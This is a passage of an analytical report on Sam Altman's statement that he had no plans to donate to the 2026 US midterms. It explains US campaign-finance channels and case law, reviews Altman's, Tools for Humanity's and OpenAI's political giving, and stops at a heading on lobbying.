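# Sam Altman's decision not to donate to the 2026 US midterm elections

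## How money reaches US federal elections

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is one of the few leading AI developers. On 3 June 2026 he told reporters at the US Capitol that he did not think he had plans to make any political donations. The midterms on 3 November 2026 filled every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and so decided who would write or block federal AI law. One unresolved dispute was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Republicans had put a moratorium on state AI rules into a 2025 budget bill, but the moratorium failed, according to the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025), a digest from a legal institute that favours tighter limits on political money.

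How much Altman's remark rules out depends on what counts as a political donation. US law lets donors give political money through several channels, each with its own limit and rule on whether the donor's name becomes public. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes campaign-finance filings, oversees only some of these channels.

### The channels

A direct contribution, also called hard money, goes to a candidate's own campaign. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual may give each candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so one person can give a candidate up to $7,000, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Federal Election Cycle Contribution Limits Increased for 2025-2026* (2025). Companies, labour unions, federal contractors and foreign nationals may not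 contribute to candidates, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute*. In their regular reports, campaigns name every donor who gives more than $200, and in the last weeks before a vote they must disclose gifts of $1,000 or more within 48 hours.

Political parties can accept larger sums. An individual may give a national party committee $44,300 a year for general use, plus $132,900 a year to each of its special accounts, which pay for conventions, legal disputes and headquarters buildings.

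A company can set up a political action committee (PAC), legally called a separate segregated fund (SSF), which collects money from its people and gives it to candidates. The company may pay the PAC's running costs, but according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF*, it may not add its own money or reimburse staff who give. The PAC may ask only a "restricted class" for contributions. Among employees, the FEC's *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 1* (2025) defines that class as salaried staff with managerial, professional, policy-making or supervisory duties, which would include most researchers and engineers at an AI laboratory. Each may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year. A PAC that supports enough candidates to qualify as "multicandidate" may give each of them up to $5,000 per election, somewhat more than an individual can. The PAC discloses donors who give more than $200, as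 campaigns do.

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It mainly makes independent expenditures, which is spending for or against a candidate, usually on advertising, without any campaign's involvement. Individuals, companies and unions may give to super PACs, but the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals, federal contractors and national banks as prohibited donors. Green-card holders may give as freely as citizens, according to Political Law Briefing (2026), a law firm's guide to running a super PAC.

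The ban on political contributions by federal contractors affects some AI companies because they sell to the government. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* notes that *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that allowed companies to spend on elections, left this ban in place. A contractor may still run a company PAC funded by its employees.

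Super PACs name their donors, but often late. *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the D.C. Circuit ruling that gave rise to them, lists the reports they must file: quarterly or monthly in an election year, semiannually or monthly in other years, and once before and once after the general election. These reports must identify anyone who gives more than $200 in a year. The pre-election report for 2026 covered donations only through 14 October, so a donor who gave on 15 October could go unnamed until early December, a month after the vote. Super PACs' spending becomes public within a day or two.

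A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may do some political work as long as politics is not its main purpose. Anyone, including a company, may give it any amount, and it usually does not have to name its donors. It files a yearly tax return and may have to report certain election advertisements to the FEC. The Brennan Center estimated that groups that hide their donors spent a record $1.9 billion in the 2024 election.

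These non-profits can also give to super PACs, which then list the non-profit as the donor. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these filings do not necessarily reveal the original source of the money. Leading the Future, the AI industry's main network in these midterms and the rival of the Anthropic-backed Public First, paired super PACs with 501(c)(4) groups from the start.

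The remaining channels lie outside federal elections, but a technology executive could also use them to buy influence. Ballot-measure committees campaign for or against proposed state laws that voters decide on directly. State rules apply, and companies may give without limit because the Supreme Court has held since 1978 that states cannot ban corporate spending on referenda, where there is no officeholder on the ballot to corrupt. Large states such as California publish the names of major donors. The Brennan Center reported that by October 2025 the two sides of a single California measure on congressional districts had raised $130 million.

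An inaugural fund pays for the festivities when a president takes office. Donations are unlimited, companies may give, and the committee must name donors of $200 or more within 90 days of the ceremony. Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to the fund for Donald Trump's second inauguration, which took in $245 million. Because the election is already over, these donations don't count as campaign contributions, so someone who gave $1 million to an inaugural fund can truthfully say they gave nothing to any campaign.

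Lobbying means paying people to press officials directly, and the law sets no limit on spending for it. Companies and lobbying firms file quarterly reports showing how much they spent, on which issues, and which parts of government they contacted, but not what they said. Lobbyists must also report their own political contributions twice a year, and campaigns must name any lobbyist who raises more than $23,300 for them from other people (the 2025 threshold, adjusted each year for inflation). An executive who is not a lobbyist can hold a fundraiser at home and bring a candidate far more than $7,000 in other people's cheques without the campaign having to name the host under that rule.

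### Why a super PAC can take $25 million and a candidate $3,500

Three court decisions produced this gap. In 1974 Congress capped at $1,000 both what a person could give to a candidate and what a person could spend independently in support of one. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the cap on giving but struck down the cap on independent spending. According to the FEC's *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Court reasoned that limiting spending limits speech, because reaching an audience costs money. It found that a limit on giving restricts speech less, because a contribution expresses support whatever its size. It reasoned that a large gift to a candidate can buy a favour, while an advertisement the candidate did not arrange is less useful as payment for one. The Court also upheld disclosure requirements, partly because donors' names help voters judge candidates and help officials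 detect violations.

*Buckley* did not change the rules for companies, and Congress soon barred them again from independent spending. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in January 2010 in *Citizens United v. FEC*, a case about a non-profit corporation's film attacking Hillary Clinton. The Court held that independent expenditures do not corrupt, whoever pays for them. It reached this conclusion by narrowing the meaning of corruption to the exchange of money for official favours, so that gratitude and better access to a politician no longer counted.

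*SpeechNow* followed two months later. David Keating ran a small group that wanted to advertise against two members of Congress. One supporter, Fred Young, was ready to give it $110,000, but the law capped gifts to such groups at $5,000 a year. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can giving money to a group that does nothing else. The government therefore had no interest that could justify restricting donors' rights. The court struck down the limit but upheld the requirements to register and disclose donors. Groups that raise unlimited money for independent spending under these rules are called super PACs.

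The courts allow limits on political donations only to prevent corruption, which they define as exchanging money for favours. They hold that paying for an advertisement cannot be part of such an exchange if the advertisement is not coordinated with a candidate. By this reasoning, the size of a donation that funds these advertisements does not matter, whether it is $25 or $25 million. The $3,500 limit on donations made directly to a candidate survives because the candidate could give a favour in return.

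The claim about uncoordinated advertisements is the weakest part of this reasoning. In 1976 the justices said only that independent spending did not "presently appear" to carry a comparable danger, which left room for later evidence. *Citizens United* turned that observation into a rule of law. In *SpeechNow* the FEC argued that candidates feel grateful to groups that help them and give the donors preferential access. The appeals court did not find this false, but said the argument had no merit after *Citizens United*. The legality of a $25 million gift is therefore not evidence of whether it buys influence.

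Two later Supreme Court rulings removed other limits. In 2014 the Court ended the cap on one person's total giving across all candidates and parties. OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) places that ruling in a line of decisions going back to *Citizens United*. On 30 June 2026, four weeks after Altman spoke, the Court removed the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Contribution limits for individuals and company PACs did not change, according to *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a client note from the law firm Covington.

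### One donor with $1 million

Suppose a US citizen who is a senior manager at an AI company sets aside $1 million at the start of 2026 for that year's midterms.

A donor with $1 million can give up to $7,000 of it to her favourite Senate candidate. She cannot give more through colleagues, because the law forbids contributions in another person's name. But she can give $7,000 each to 142 candidates, which would leave her with $6,000. Before 2014, a cap on her total contributions would have stopped her long before she reached that number.

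A party can take the whole sum. Each party has three national committees, one for the party as a whole, one for the Senate and one for the House. Their general accounts can take $44,300 each from her in 2026, or $132,900 together. The committees also have seven special accounts between them, which can take $132,900 each, or $930,300 together. The total is $1,063,200 in a single year. Most of that has to be spent on lawyers, buildings and conventions, which leaves $132,900 for campaigning. Since the June ruling, the party may coordinate with her Senate candidate on how to spend that $132,900. If she instructs it to do so, however, the gift counts against her $7,000 limit under the "earmarking" rule, which is still in force and is described in the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026).

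Her employer's PAC can take $5,000 from her in 2026.

A donor who wants to spend $1 million on one Senate race can give it all to a super PAC, which can spend the full amount on advertisements about that race. The super PAC cannot give the candidate any of the money or let the campaign decide when the advertisements run, and it names the donor in its next report. To stay anonymous, she can instead give the $1 million to a 501(c)(4) non-profit, which may run some advertisements itself or pass money on to a super PAC under its own name. She gives up some control by doing so, because the non-profit must devote most of its effort to something other than elections.

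She could also spend the money on a state ballot measure or on lobbyists. An inaugural fund is not an option in 2026 because the next president doesn't take office until January 2029.

If the $1 million belongs to her company instead, the company cannot give any of it to the candidate, the party or its own PAC. It can give to the 501(c)(4) and, unless it holds a federal contract, to the super PAC. Nearly all of the company's legal election money therefore goes through channels with no contribution limit.

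### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC had no quorum from the start of 2026 through the midterms. It has six seats and needs four commissioners to do its main business. It fell below four on 1 May 2025, according to the *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), which its lawyers filed in federal court to explain that the agency could not authorise a defence of the lawsuit. Two commissioners, both Democrats, remained in office throughout the campaign. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) described the cycle as on course to be the most expensive on record.

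Without four members the commission cannot issue rules, hold hearings or enforce the law, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also cannot give binding advice to a donor or committee unsure whether a plan is legal. (*SpeechNow* began after Keating's group asked for such advice in 2007, when the FEC was also short of commissioners, and got only an unfavourable draft.) The limits and disclosure duties still apply, and the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes. FEC staff kept processing and publishing reports and flagging contributions that looked too large, according to Max Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026) in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*. The public record of who gave what in 2026 is therefore about as good as in other years. But no civil regulator was able to punish donors and committees, which probably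 mattered most for the ban on coordination, because a breach rarely shows in a filing and takes an investigation to prove.

President Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission in February 2026. A Senate committee did not advance them until December, on a party-line vote, as Greenwood reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December and was likely to confirm them. By then, more than 300 enforcement cases were waiting, and about a third of them were close to the five-year deadline for civil penalties. For violations in the 2026 campaign, that deadline falls in 2031.

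## What Altman said on 3 June 2026

Altman made the remark on Wednesday 3 June, a day he spent lobbying in Washington. Semafor reported that he met the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson; the Democratic leaders in the House and Senate, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer; Senator Bernie Sanders; and other House Democrats working on AI policy. He also met administration officials, including Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser. The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government test new models for up to 30 days before release. Altman wrote on social media that the order "gets the balance right", according to UPI's *OpenAI CEO Altman to meet with politicians, officials in D.C* (2026).

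Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, reported for Reuters that Altman would argue against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model. He would also ask Congress to increase funding for the Commerce Department's model testing, whose results developers are free to ignore. OpenAI wanted national rules that built on existing state laws, whereas Republicans had earlier tried to override those laws. The company was also preparing for a stock-market listing, and Rozen noted that federal requirements could hurt its profits by slowing new models.

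Congress was unlikely to settle any of this before the election. When Semafor asked whether a bill could pass in 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, answered, "It's June." Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterms, when they might have more say over the bill. The Congress elected in November would therefore probably write the law Altman had come to discuss, so reporters had good reason to ask whether he would donate to any campaigns.

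### An hour with Bernie Sanders

Sanders, a Vermont independent and self-described democratic socialist, told CNN that Altman had requested their meeting. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership*, an Associated Press article, that the two met in Sanders's Senate office for nearly an hour. They met because of a plan Sanders had just announced for the public to own 50% of the leading AI companies.

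During the hour, Sanders also objected to the AI industry's growing spending on elections. His spokesman, Jeremy Slevin, said afterwards, "Unfortunately, Sam Altman did not commit to any of those." Altman called the conversation "great" and said the two "obviously don't agree on everything".

Slevin works for Sanders and had a reason to stress what Altman withheld, but nothing Altman said contradicts him. What Sanders wanted Altman to commit to on elections is less clear. Cappelletti and Kim report only that Sanders expressed opposition to the spending, and they place Slevin's "those" after both that objection and the 50% stake. Altman could easily have promised to keep his own money out of the midterms, since he told reporters something close to that the same day. But Sanders's complaint was about the industry, and to satisfy him Altman would probably have had to speak against donors he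 did not control, and against Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, with whom he worked every day. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

### The words

Altman took questions from reporters after he left Sanders. He said "I don't think I have plans" to make political donations. He sympathized with people in his industry who had promised money to campaigns, given the growing hostility towards AI. "You can't hold us to a different standard than all of our competitors," he said. "If they're trying to use money to gang up on us ..." He also said, "I would love to see money out of politics in general."

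The fullest English version of these sentences is in Everhem's *Why Sam Altman is Keeping His Wallet Closed for the 2026 Midterms*, a hostile commentary on a little-known website, which would be weak evidence by itself. But *OpenAI首席执行官称自己不打算为2026年美国中期选举捐* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 新浪财经, carried most of the same remarks in translation just after midnight Washington time. The two versions match closely enough that both probably come from one English news report, and the quotations are very likely accurate.

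The two reports give the remarks in a different order. Everhem opens with Altman's wish to see money out of politics, which makes it look like his reason for not donating. In the Chinese item, he first defends the industry's donors, then qualifies that defense with a wish for new rules. If he spoke in that order, he was saying that his side may spend for as long as its rivals do, though he would prefer a system in which nobody did. He was not offering his decision not to donate as an example for others to follow.

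Altman's wish to get money out of politics "in general" commits him to very little. He named no bill in the reported remarks, and an ordinary bill could not achieve this while *Buckley* and *Citizens United* stand. It would take a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Supreme Court.

### How much "I don't think I have plans" rules out

When Altman spoke about donations, he was describing his intentions on one afternoon, five months before the vote. He hedged twice, by speaking only of plans, which can change, and by saying he did not think he had any. Donating in September would therefore not break his word, as it would if he had said "I will not donate".

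Some of the coverage turned Altman's statement that he had no plans to donate into a firm refusal. The headline of JurisHour's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Rules Out Political Donations for 2026 US Elections* makes this stronger claim, but the text says only that he "currently has no plans". Everhem wrote that he would not put in "a single dime". Techmeme, a site that collects technology headlines, correctly kept to "no plans".

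It is also unclear what counts as a donation. The remark is best read as covering gifts to super PACs, because people ordinarily call these political donations, and because they have no cap and so matter most for someone with billions of dollars. If Altman had given Leading the Future $10 million the following week, people would fairly have called him dishonest, though if he had done it in October he could have said that his plans had changed. A gift to a 501(c)(4) non-profit is harder to classify, and would probably have stayed secret.

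Altman's remark may not have covered state elections. The news reports presented it as being about the federal midterms, but many states elected governors and legislators on the same day, and some voted on ballot measures. OpenAI had a direct interest in those contests. In a preview of Altman's visit, Semafor reported that the company was pushing for key states to pass matching AI laws, which together would work as a national standard. Having no plans for political donations would, taken literally, cover a donation to a candidate for governor, but having no plans for the midterms, the version most readers saw, might not.

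Even read broadly, Altman's remark does not cover several ways of helping a candidate. He could still host a fundraiser, where the money comes from the guests, or lobby, as he was doing that day. A company he helped to found could also give in its own name. Altman said only that he himself had no plans to donate, and nobody appears to have asked about his companies.

"No plans to donate" also did not cover past donations. Federal contributions for the 2026 midterms had been accumulating since January 2025, and Altman had already made some, including $7,000 to a fund for Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. The headlines therefore did not mean that he had stayed out of the midterms altogether.

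### Who "us" is

Altman switched from "I" to "we" partway through his answer, saying that he had no plans to donate but that "we" had to be able to fight back. His defence of the industry's donors depends on whom he meant by "we".

The literal reading is OpenAI, since companies have competitors. But two days earlier OpenAI had published a statement saying that it had not donated to any super PAC or political campaign, as Business News Orange County (2026) reported in a reposted Business Insider article. The company had no employee-funded PAC either. On this reading Altman was defending a right that OpenAI had not used, which fits "have to be able to" because the phrase is about having an option. But this reading doesn't explain the first half of the complaint, since critics can hardly hold a company to an unfair standard over election spending it has not done.

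Another reading is that Altman meant the whole AI industry. That fits the sympathy he expressed for donors facing public hostility, but not the word "competitors", since OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, is also part of the industry and had paid for much of Public First. He seems to have conflated two opponents, a public that was turning against AI and rival companies with money in politics. Spending to counter public hostility defends the whole industry, while spending to counter a rival is a fight between two companies over the rules that will govern them both.

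Altman's answer as a whole makes most sense if "us" loosely means OpenAI and the people who run it, including Brockman. Critics had been attacking Brockman's donations, which were already being used to fight back. If Altman meant this, he was treating Brockman's $25 million as part of OpenAI's self-defence, though the company had distanced itself from the same donations on Monday. Those positions are hard to reconcile. Either the gifts are a private citizen's politics, in which case rivals' spending against OpenAI does not justify them, or they are OpenAI's answer to its rivals, in which case "OpenAI has not donated" is accurate but leaves out the important part. Altman was speaking off the cuff, and one pronoun is not enough to establish what he believed. Still, the slip is easy to make if people inside the company think of Brockman's money as helping their side.

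His claim that rivals were using money against OpenAI was at least partly true. Anthropic's support for Public First is the clearest case, and the lobbying figures also support the claim. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put Anthropic's federal lobbying at $1.6 million in the first three months of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier. OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000, and Meta, another AI competitor, spent $7.1 million. But "gang up" overstates it, because these companies did not all want the same thing. On the same day, Altman promoted an approach to state law that drew on an Illinois measure Anthropic also supported.

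### First reactions

Sanders's office complained after the meeting that Altman had promised nothing. The technology press was more interested in what the remark implied about Leading the Future. Techmeme's headline of 4 June, preserved in Latent Space's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from PAC, says no plans for midterm donations*, paired Altman's lack of plans with OpenAI's attempt to distance itself from the network Brockman backs. The pairing makes the two look like one policy, and they may have been. But Altman said he understood the donors, which was kinder to them than his company had been on Monday.

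*The Great A.I. PAC Crackup* (Krietzberg, 2026) appeared the same day in the newsletter company Puck. It opened with Altman's round of meetings, whose purpose Krietzberg took to be persuading Washington not to "strangle his company in red tape". That is a fair description, and it affects how much credit Altman's remark deserves. He needed goodwill from both parties that week, and OpenAI was about to ask the public to buy its shares, so large gifts to either side would have been awkward. He may sincerely dislike money in politics, but in June 2026 he also had ordinary business reasons not to donate.

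By October he was speaking more firmly. In an interview with Politico, summarised in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he said that he no longer gave to any political candidate, that pouring money into politics would not make the public feel better about AI, and that many people in the industry were not listening. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026), published by the conservative site Townhall on 5 October, had already described him as admitting that the industry's political spending had failed.

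The October statement is stronger than the June one because it describes a settled practice, whereas in June he said only that he had no plans to donate. It is also narrower, because "any political candidate" covers only direct contributions, which the law already capped, and leaves out super PACs, parties and non-profits. His view of the other donors had changed more. In June he defended their need to fight back, but four months later he thought their money was not winning the public over. These views are consistent, since a company may have every right to answer its rivals' advertisements and still find that voters like AI no better afterwards.

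## Altman's own record of political giving

Altman told Politico in October 2026 that he no longer gave to political candidates. He had donated since the 2010s, and for most of that time he gave to Democrats. The Brennan Center describes him as a former registered Democrat who gave six-figure sums to support Joe Biden's 2020 presidential campaign and Democrats in the Senate. The law capped gifts to Biden's own campaign at a few thousand dollars, so most of the Biden money must have gone through party committees or super PACs, which can accept larger gifts.

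Altman has given Democrats more than $1 million in total, according to MEAWW, an entertainment-news site and a weak source. The site found only one Republican recipient, Representative Patrick McHenry, who got $2,700. After the 2016 election, Altman called Trump's victory "the worst thing to happen in my life", according to Capital Brief's *Sam Altman pledges $1.6m to Donald Trump’s inauguration fund*.

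### The move towards Trump

The pattern changed in October 2024, a month before the presidential election, when Altman gave $3,300 each, the legal maximum per election at the time, to two Republican senators, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. He probably wanted to be on good terms with senators who would matter to his industry whoever won the White House. Both later became central to the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, but the budget bill that contained it was still months away, so it is very unlikely that he gave the money to influence a vote on it.

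After Trump won, OpenAI confirmed on 13 December that Altman would give $1 million to the inaugural fund. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country’* (2024) attributes the gift to OpenAI, but the Associated Press story beneath it says the money was Altman's own. The Brennan Center calls it his biggest political contribution. Altman said in a statement that "President Trump will lead our country into the age of AI" and that he was eager to support him.

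A $1 million donation was close to standard among the technology executives who attended Trump's inauguration. *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, a report by Public Citizen, a consumer group hostile to the industry, lists eight of these executives and shows $1 million donations for six, including Altman. Altman also had another reason to seek Trump's goodwill. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, was about to help run a cost-cutting office for the new president, though Altman said he was "not that worried" about Musk's influence.

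On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Altman joined him to announce Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion of AI data centres. In March he attended a dinner that Trump hosted for donors at Mar-a-Lago, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that profiles executives with ties to the government.

That same month he reportedly hosted a fundraiser on AI for Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who had introduced bills to regulate the technology while promoting investment in it. The amount the event raised is not public. Two other OpenAI executives gave about $3,500 each to Warner's joint fundraising committee between 20 and 23 March, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the technology industry's political money. Those gifts may have come from the event. If so, they were probably a small part of the total, since fundraisers are meant to collect money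 from many guests.

On 4 July 2025 Altman wrote on X that he was "politically homeless", though he did not say he had become a Republican. Lutz (2025), in *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself ‘politically homeless’*, read the post as a public break with the Democrats. Altman faulted the party for drifting away from innovation and entrepreneurship, and called for "technocapitalism", by which he meant encouraging people to build wealth through innovation and then spreading that wealth widely.

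Others still saw Altman as a Trump ally. The day after the midterms, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman Makes Weird Tweet After Bruising Midterm Results* that he had spent years by the president's side. That fits Altman's public appearances since December 2024, but his gifts to candidates were split much more evenly between the parties.

### Gifts in the 2025–26 cycle

The San Francisco Chronicle searched federal, state and local records for the 2025–26 cycle and found eight gifts from Altman totalling $31,100. He gave $17,100 to Democrats and $14,000 to Republicans, according to *AI高層政治捐款積極 兩黨皆涉足* (2026), a report on the analysis in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報.

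Other records make it possible to work out where about two-thirds of the money went. The Brennan Center reported in October 2025 that Altman had given the legal maximum that year to four Republican members of Congress. Citation Needed lists gifts of $3,500 from OpenAI donors to three of them, without naming the donors. For the fourth, Darin LaHood, it lists $10,500, of which two of Altman's colleagues account for $7,000. That leaves another $3,500. Four gifts of $3,500 come to exactly the $14,000 in the Chronicle's count, so these are very likely all of Altman's Republican gifts in the cycle. ("Maximum" here means the maximum for one election, so he could have given each of them twice as much.)

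Warner's joint committee received $14,005 from people at OpenAI, and the two colleagues gave $7,005 of that. The same subtraction leaves $7,000, which matches the largest gift the Chronicle found.

| Recipient | Why the recipient matters to AI companies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Mark Warner (D, Virginia) | Vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee; wants oversight of AI | $7,000 |
| Sen. Thom Tillis (R, North Carolina) | The only senator who did not vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws | $3,500 |
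| Rep. Brett Guthrie (R, Kentucky) | Chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee; backed the moratorium | $3,500 |
| Rep. Darin LaHood (R, Illinois) | Favours measures against Chinese competitors | $3,500 |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (R, South Dakota) | Member of the Senate's bipartisan AI working group | $3,500 |
| Other gifts to Democrats | Recipients not identified | $10,100 |

Part of that last $10,100 may have been counted twice. A joint committee splits each gift between a candidate's campaign and a party, which then report their shares again. One colleague's $3,500 gift to Warner's committee on 23 March appears again in the tracker as $3,300 to Warner's own campaign on 24 March. If the Chronicle's count includes such repeats, Altman's real total could be as low as $21,000. The $10,100 could also include gifts to state or local candidates, which the Chronicle counted too.

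All five identified recipients had some say over AI policy, but they disagreed about it. Guthrie wanted Congress to override state AI laws, while Warner wanted more oversight of the industry. Altman's giving looks more like a chief executive paying for access to whoever was writing the rules than a donor trying to help one party win. The table is not evidence that he rewarded particular votes. The Brennan Center dates the Republican gifts only to 2025, so his gift to Tillis may have come before or after the Senate voted on the moratorium.

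Altman had already given at least $21,000 towards the midterms when he said in June 2026 that he had no plans to donate. That sum was probably most or all of his giving for the cycle.

No gift from Altman after 3 June is publicly known. The Chronicle published its analysis in early October, when campaigns that report quarterly had disclosed their donors only up to the end of June, so a $3,500 cheque to a candidate in August would not yet have appeared. A gift of several million dollars to a super PAC that summer probably would have, because many of the largest committees report monthly during an election year. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) non-profit might never be disclosed. There is therefore good evidence that he kept to his stated plan on large, disclosed gifts, but weaker evidence on smaller or undisclosed ones.

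### The $5 million from Tools for Humanity

Tools for Humanity, a company Altman co-founded, made a far larger gift in this cycle. It develops Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes to verify that they are human. On 14 January 2025, six days before the inauguration, the company gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. The Brennan Center reported in October 2025 that this was the only contribution the company had ever disclosed in federal filings.

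The super PAC MAGA Inc. reported the gift in its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025), filed on 31 July 2025, more than six months after the gift. The entry gives the company's name and a San Francisco address but names no individual. United Healthcare was the only other donor listed by Public Citizen that gave the same amount between the election and the inauguration, and its $5 million arrived on the same day.

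The gift counts towards the midterms, although its timing suggests a link to the inauguration. The 2025–26 cycle had begun two weeks earlier, and MAGA Inc. saved most of its money at first. It raised $176.9 million in the first half of 2025, spent $4.6 million, and held $196.1 million at the end of June. By January 2026, the money was meant to help Republicans keep control of Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). Nobody can trace the company's $5 million to a particular advertisement, because money is interchangeable, but it added to a fund that Republicans could use in 2026.

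Altman's part in the decision is unclear. He chaired the company in 2023 and, according to the Revolving Door Project, still did in July 2026. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, was chief executive in 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Altman did not run the company from day to day, but a source close to the matter told Fortune (2023) that he advised on product design and joined staff meetings.

There is no public evidence that he proposed the gift, approved it or supplied the money, but he probably knew about it. The company had raised $115 million in its 2023 funding round, so $5 million was a large sum for it, and a board chair would normally hear about a first political donation of that size. The gift came a month after Altman's own $1 million donation to the inaugural fund. Judging only by their timing, the two gifts look like one effort to win over the incoming administration.

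The company also had reasons to give that were unrelated to OpenAI. Cryptocurrency firms wanted friendlier regulation, and several gave to MAGA Inc. in the same six months, including Blockchain.com, which gave $5 million, and BitGo and Ava Labs, which gave $1 million each. Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm's crypto arm had invested in Tools for Humanity, personally gave $3 million. Blania and the investors could have wanted the donation even if Altman did not care about it.

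The $5 million was a gift from the company and doesn't belong in Altman's personal total, although Public Citizen comes close to counting it there by putting his name in brackets beside the company's. But omitting the gift would give a misleading picture of his influence, because it was about 160 times as large as everything he personally gave to candidates in the cycle, and all of it went to one side.

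### How much his abstention withheld

Altman's gifts to candidates, which totaled $31,100, were small by the standards of his industry. Musk and his companies had put $70 million behind Trump and Republicans for the 2026 elections by the time Public Citizen compiled its figures. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $50 million in autumn 2025, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to a super PAC in the Public First network in May 2026, as 星島日報 reported. The Brockmans gave about 1,600 times as much as Altman, and Amodei gave more than 30 times as much.

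According to White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, cryptocurrency and AI companies had spent more than $400 million in the cycle. Altman's gifts come to less than 0.01% of that.

If Altman gave the whole $31,100 before June 2026, he was averaging about $1,800 a month. If he had kept up that pace for five more months, he would have given roughly $9,000 more, which is too little to affect any race.

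The Revolving Door Project, citing Forbes, put Altman's wealth at $3.4 billion in July 2026, so a $25 million gift to a super PAC would have cost him less than 1% of it. His record gives little reason to expect a gift that large, because his biggest known contribution was the $1 million for the inauguration. But past gifts are a poor guide to what a technology billionaire will give next. Brockman's largest federal contribution before September 2025, for example, was $2,700.

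If Altman had donated, he would probably have given between a few thousand dollars and $1 million, with a small chance of tens of millions. Leading the Future could do without the likely amount because it launched with $100 million in commitments, according to the Brennan Center, half of it from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz.

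## Money from OpenAI, its president and its employees

OpenAI says it stays out of elections as a company. It explained this policy most fully in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), a post it published two days before Altman spoke to reporters. The company denied that it had given to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and promised to be "transparent" if its approach changed. It also wrote that no outside political group spoke for it, and that people should judge its views by what it said and did in public.

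The policy predated the post. In February 2026, the week Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that the company would not do the same. According to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, Lehane told CNN that OpenAI was avoiding PACs and 501(c)(4) non-profits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. He also said the issue should transcend partisan politics.

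Wanting control is a good reason not to give to someone else's super PAC, because the people who run it decide which candidates to attack. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI stayed out altogether. Under *Citizens United*, most companies can buy election advertisements directly or start their own super PAC, so OpenAI could have spent money and kept control of it.

The ban on gifts from federal contractors may explain more, since OpenAI sells to the government. Ithildin, an obscure website, lists a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon announced in June 2025 and a deal that August to offer ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency per year. Whether the ban covers OpenAI depends partly on which of its legal entities signed the deals and whether the Pentagon deal, a flexible arrangement called an "other transaction agreement", counts as a contract. The FEC lacked the quorum it needed to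 give a binding answer. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised OpenAI not to donate, so the restraint the company presents as a choice may partly have been a legal precaution.

The June post was also narrower than what Lehane told CNN. He ruled out gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, whereas the post covers PACs, candidates and campaigns and does not mention those non-profits. The omission matters because they are the recipients most able to keep a gift from OpenAI secret. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), from Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants stricter campaign-finance rules, names OpenAI and Altman among the companies and people who together gave more than $180 million to industry super PACs and groups that hide their donors. This seems to contradict the company, but the paper gives no separate figure for OpenAI, so it is more likely loose wording than evidence of a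 hidden gift.

### Lobbying in Washington

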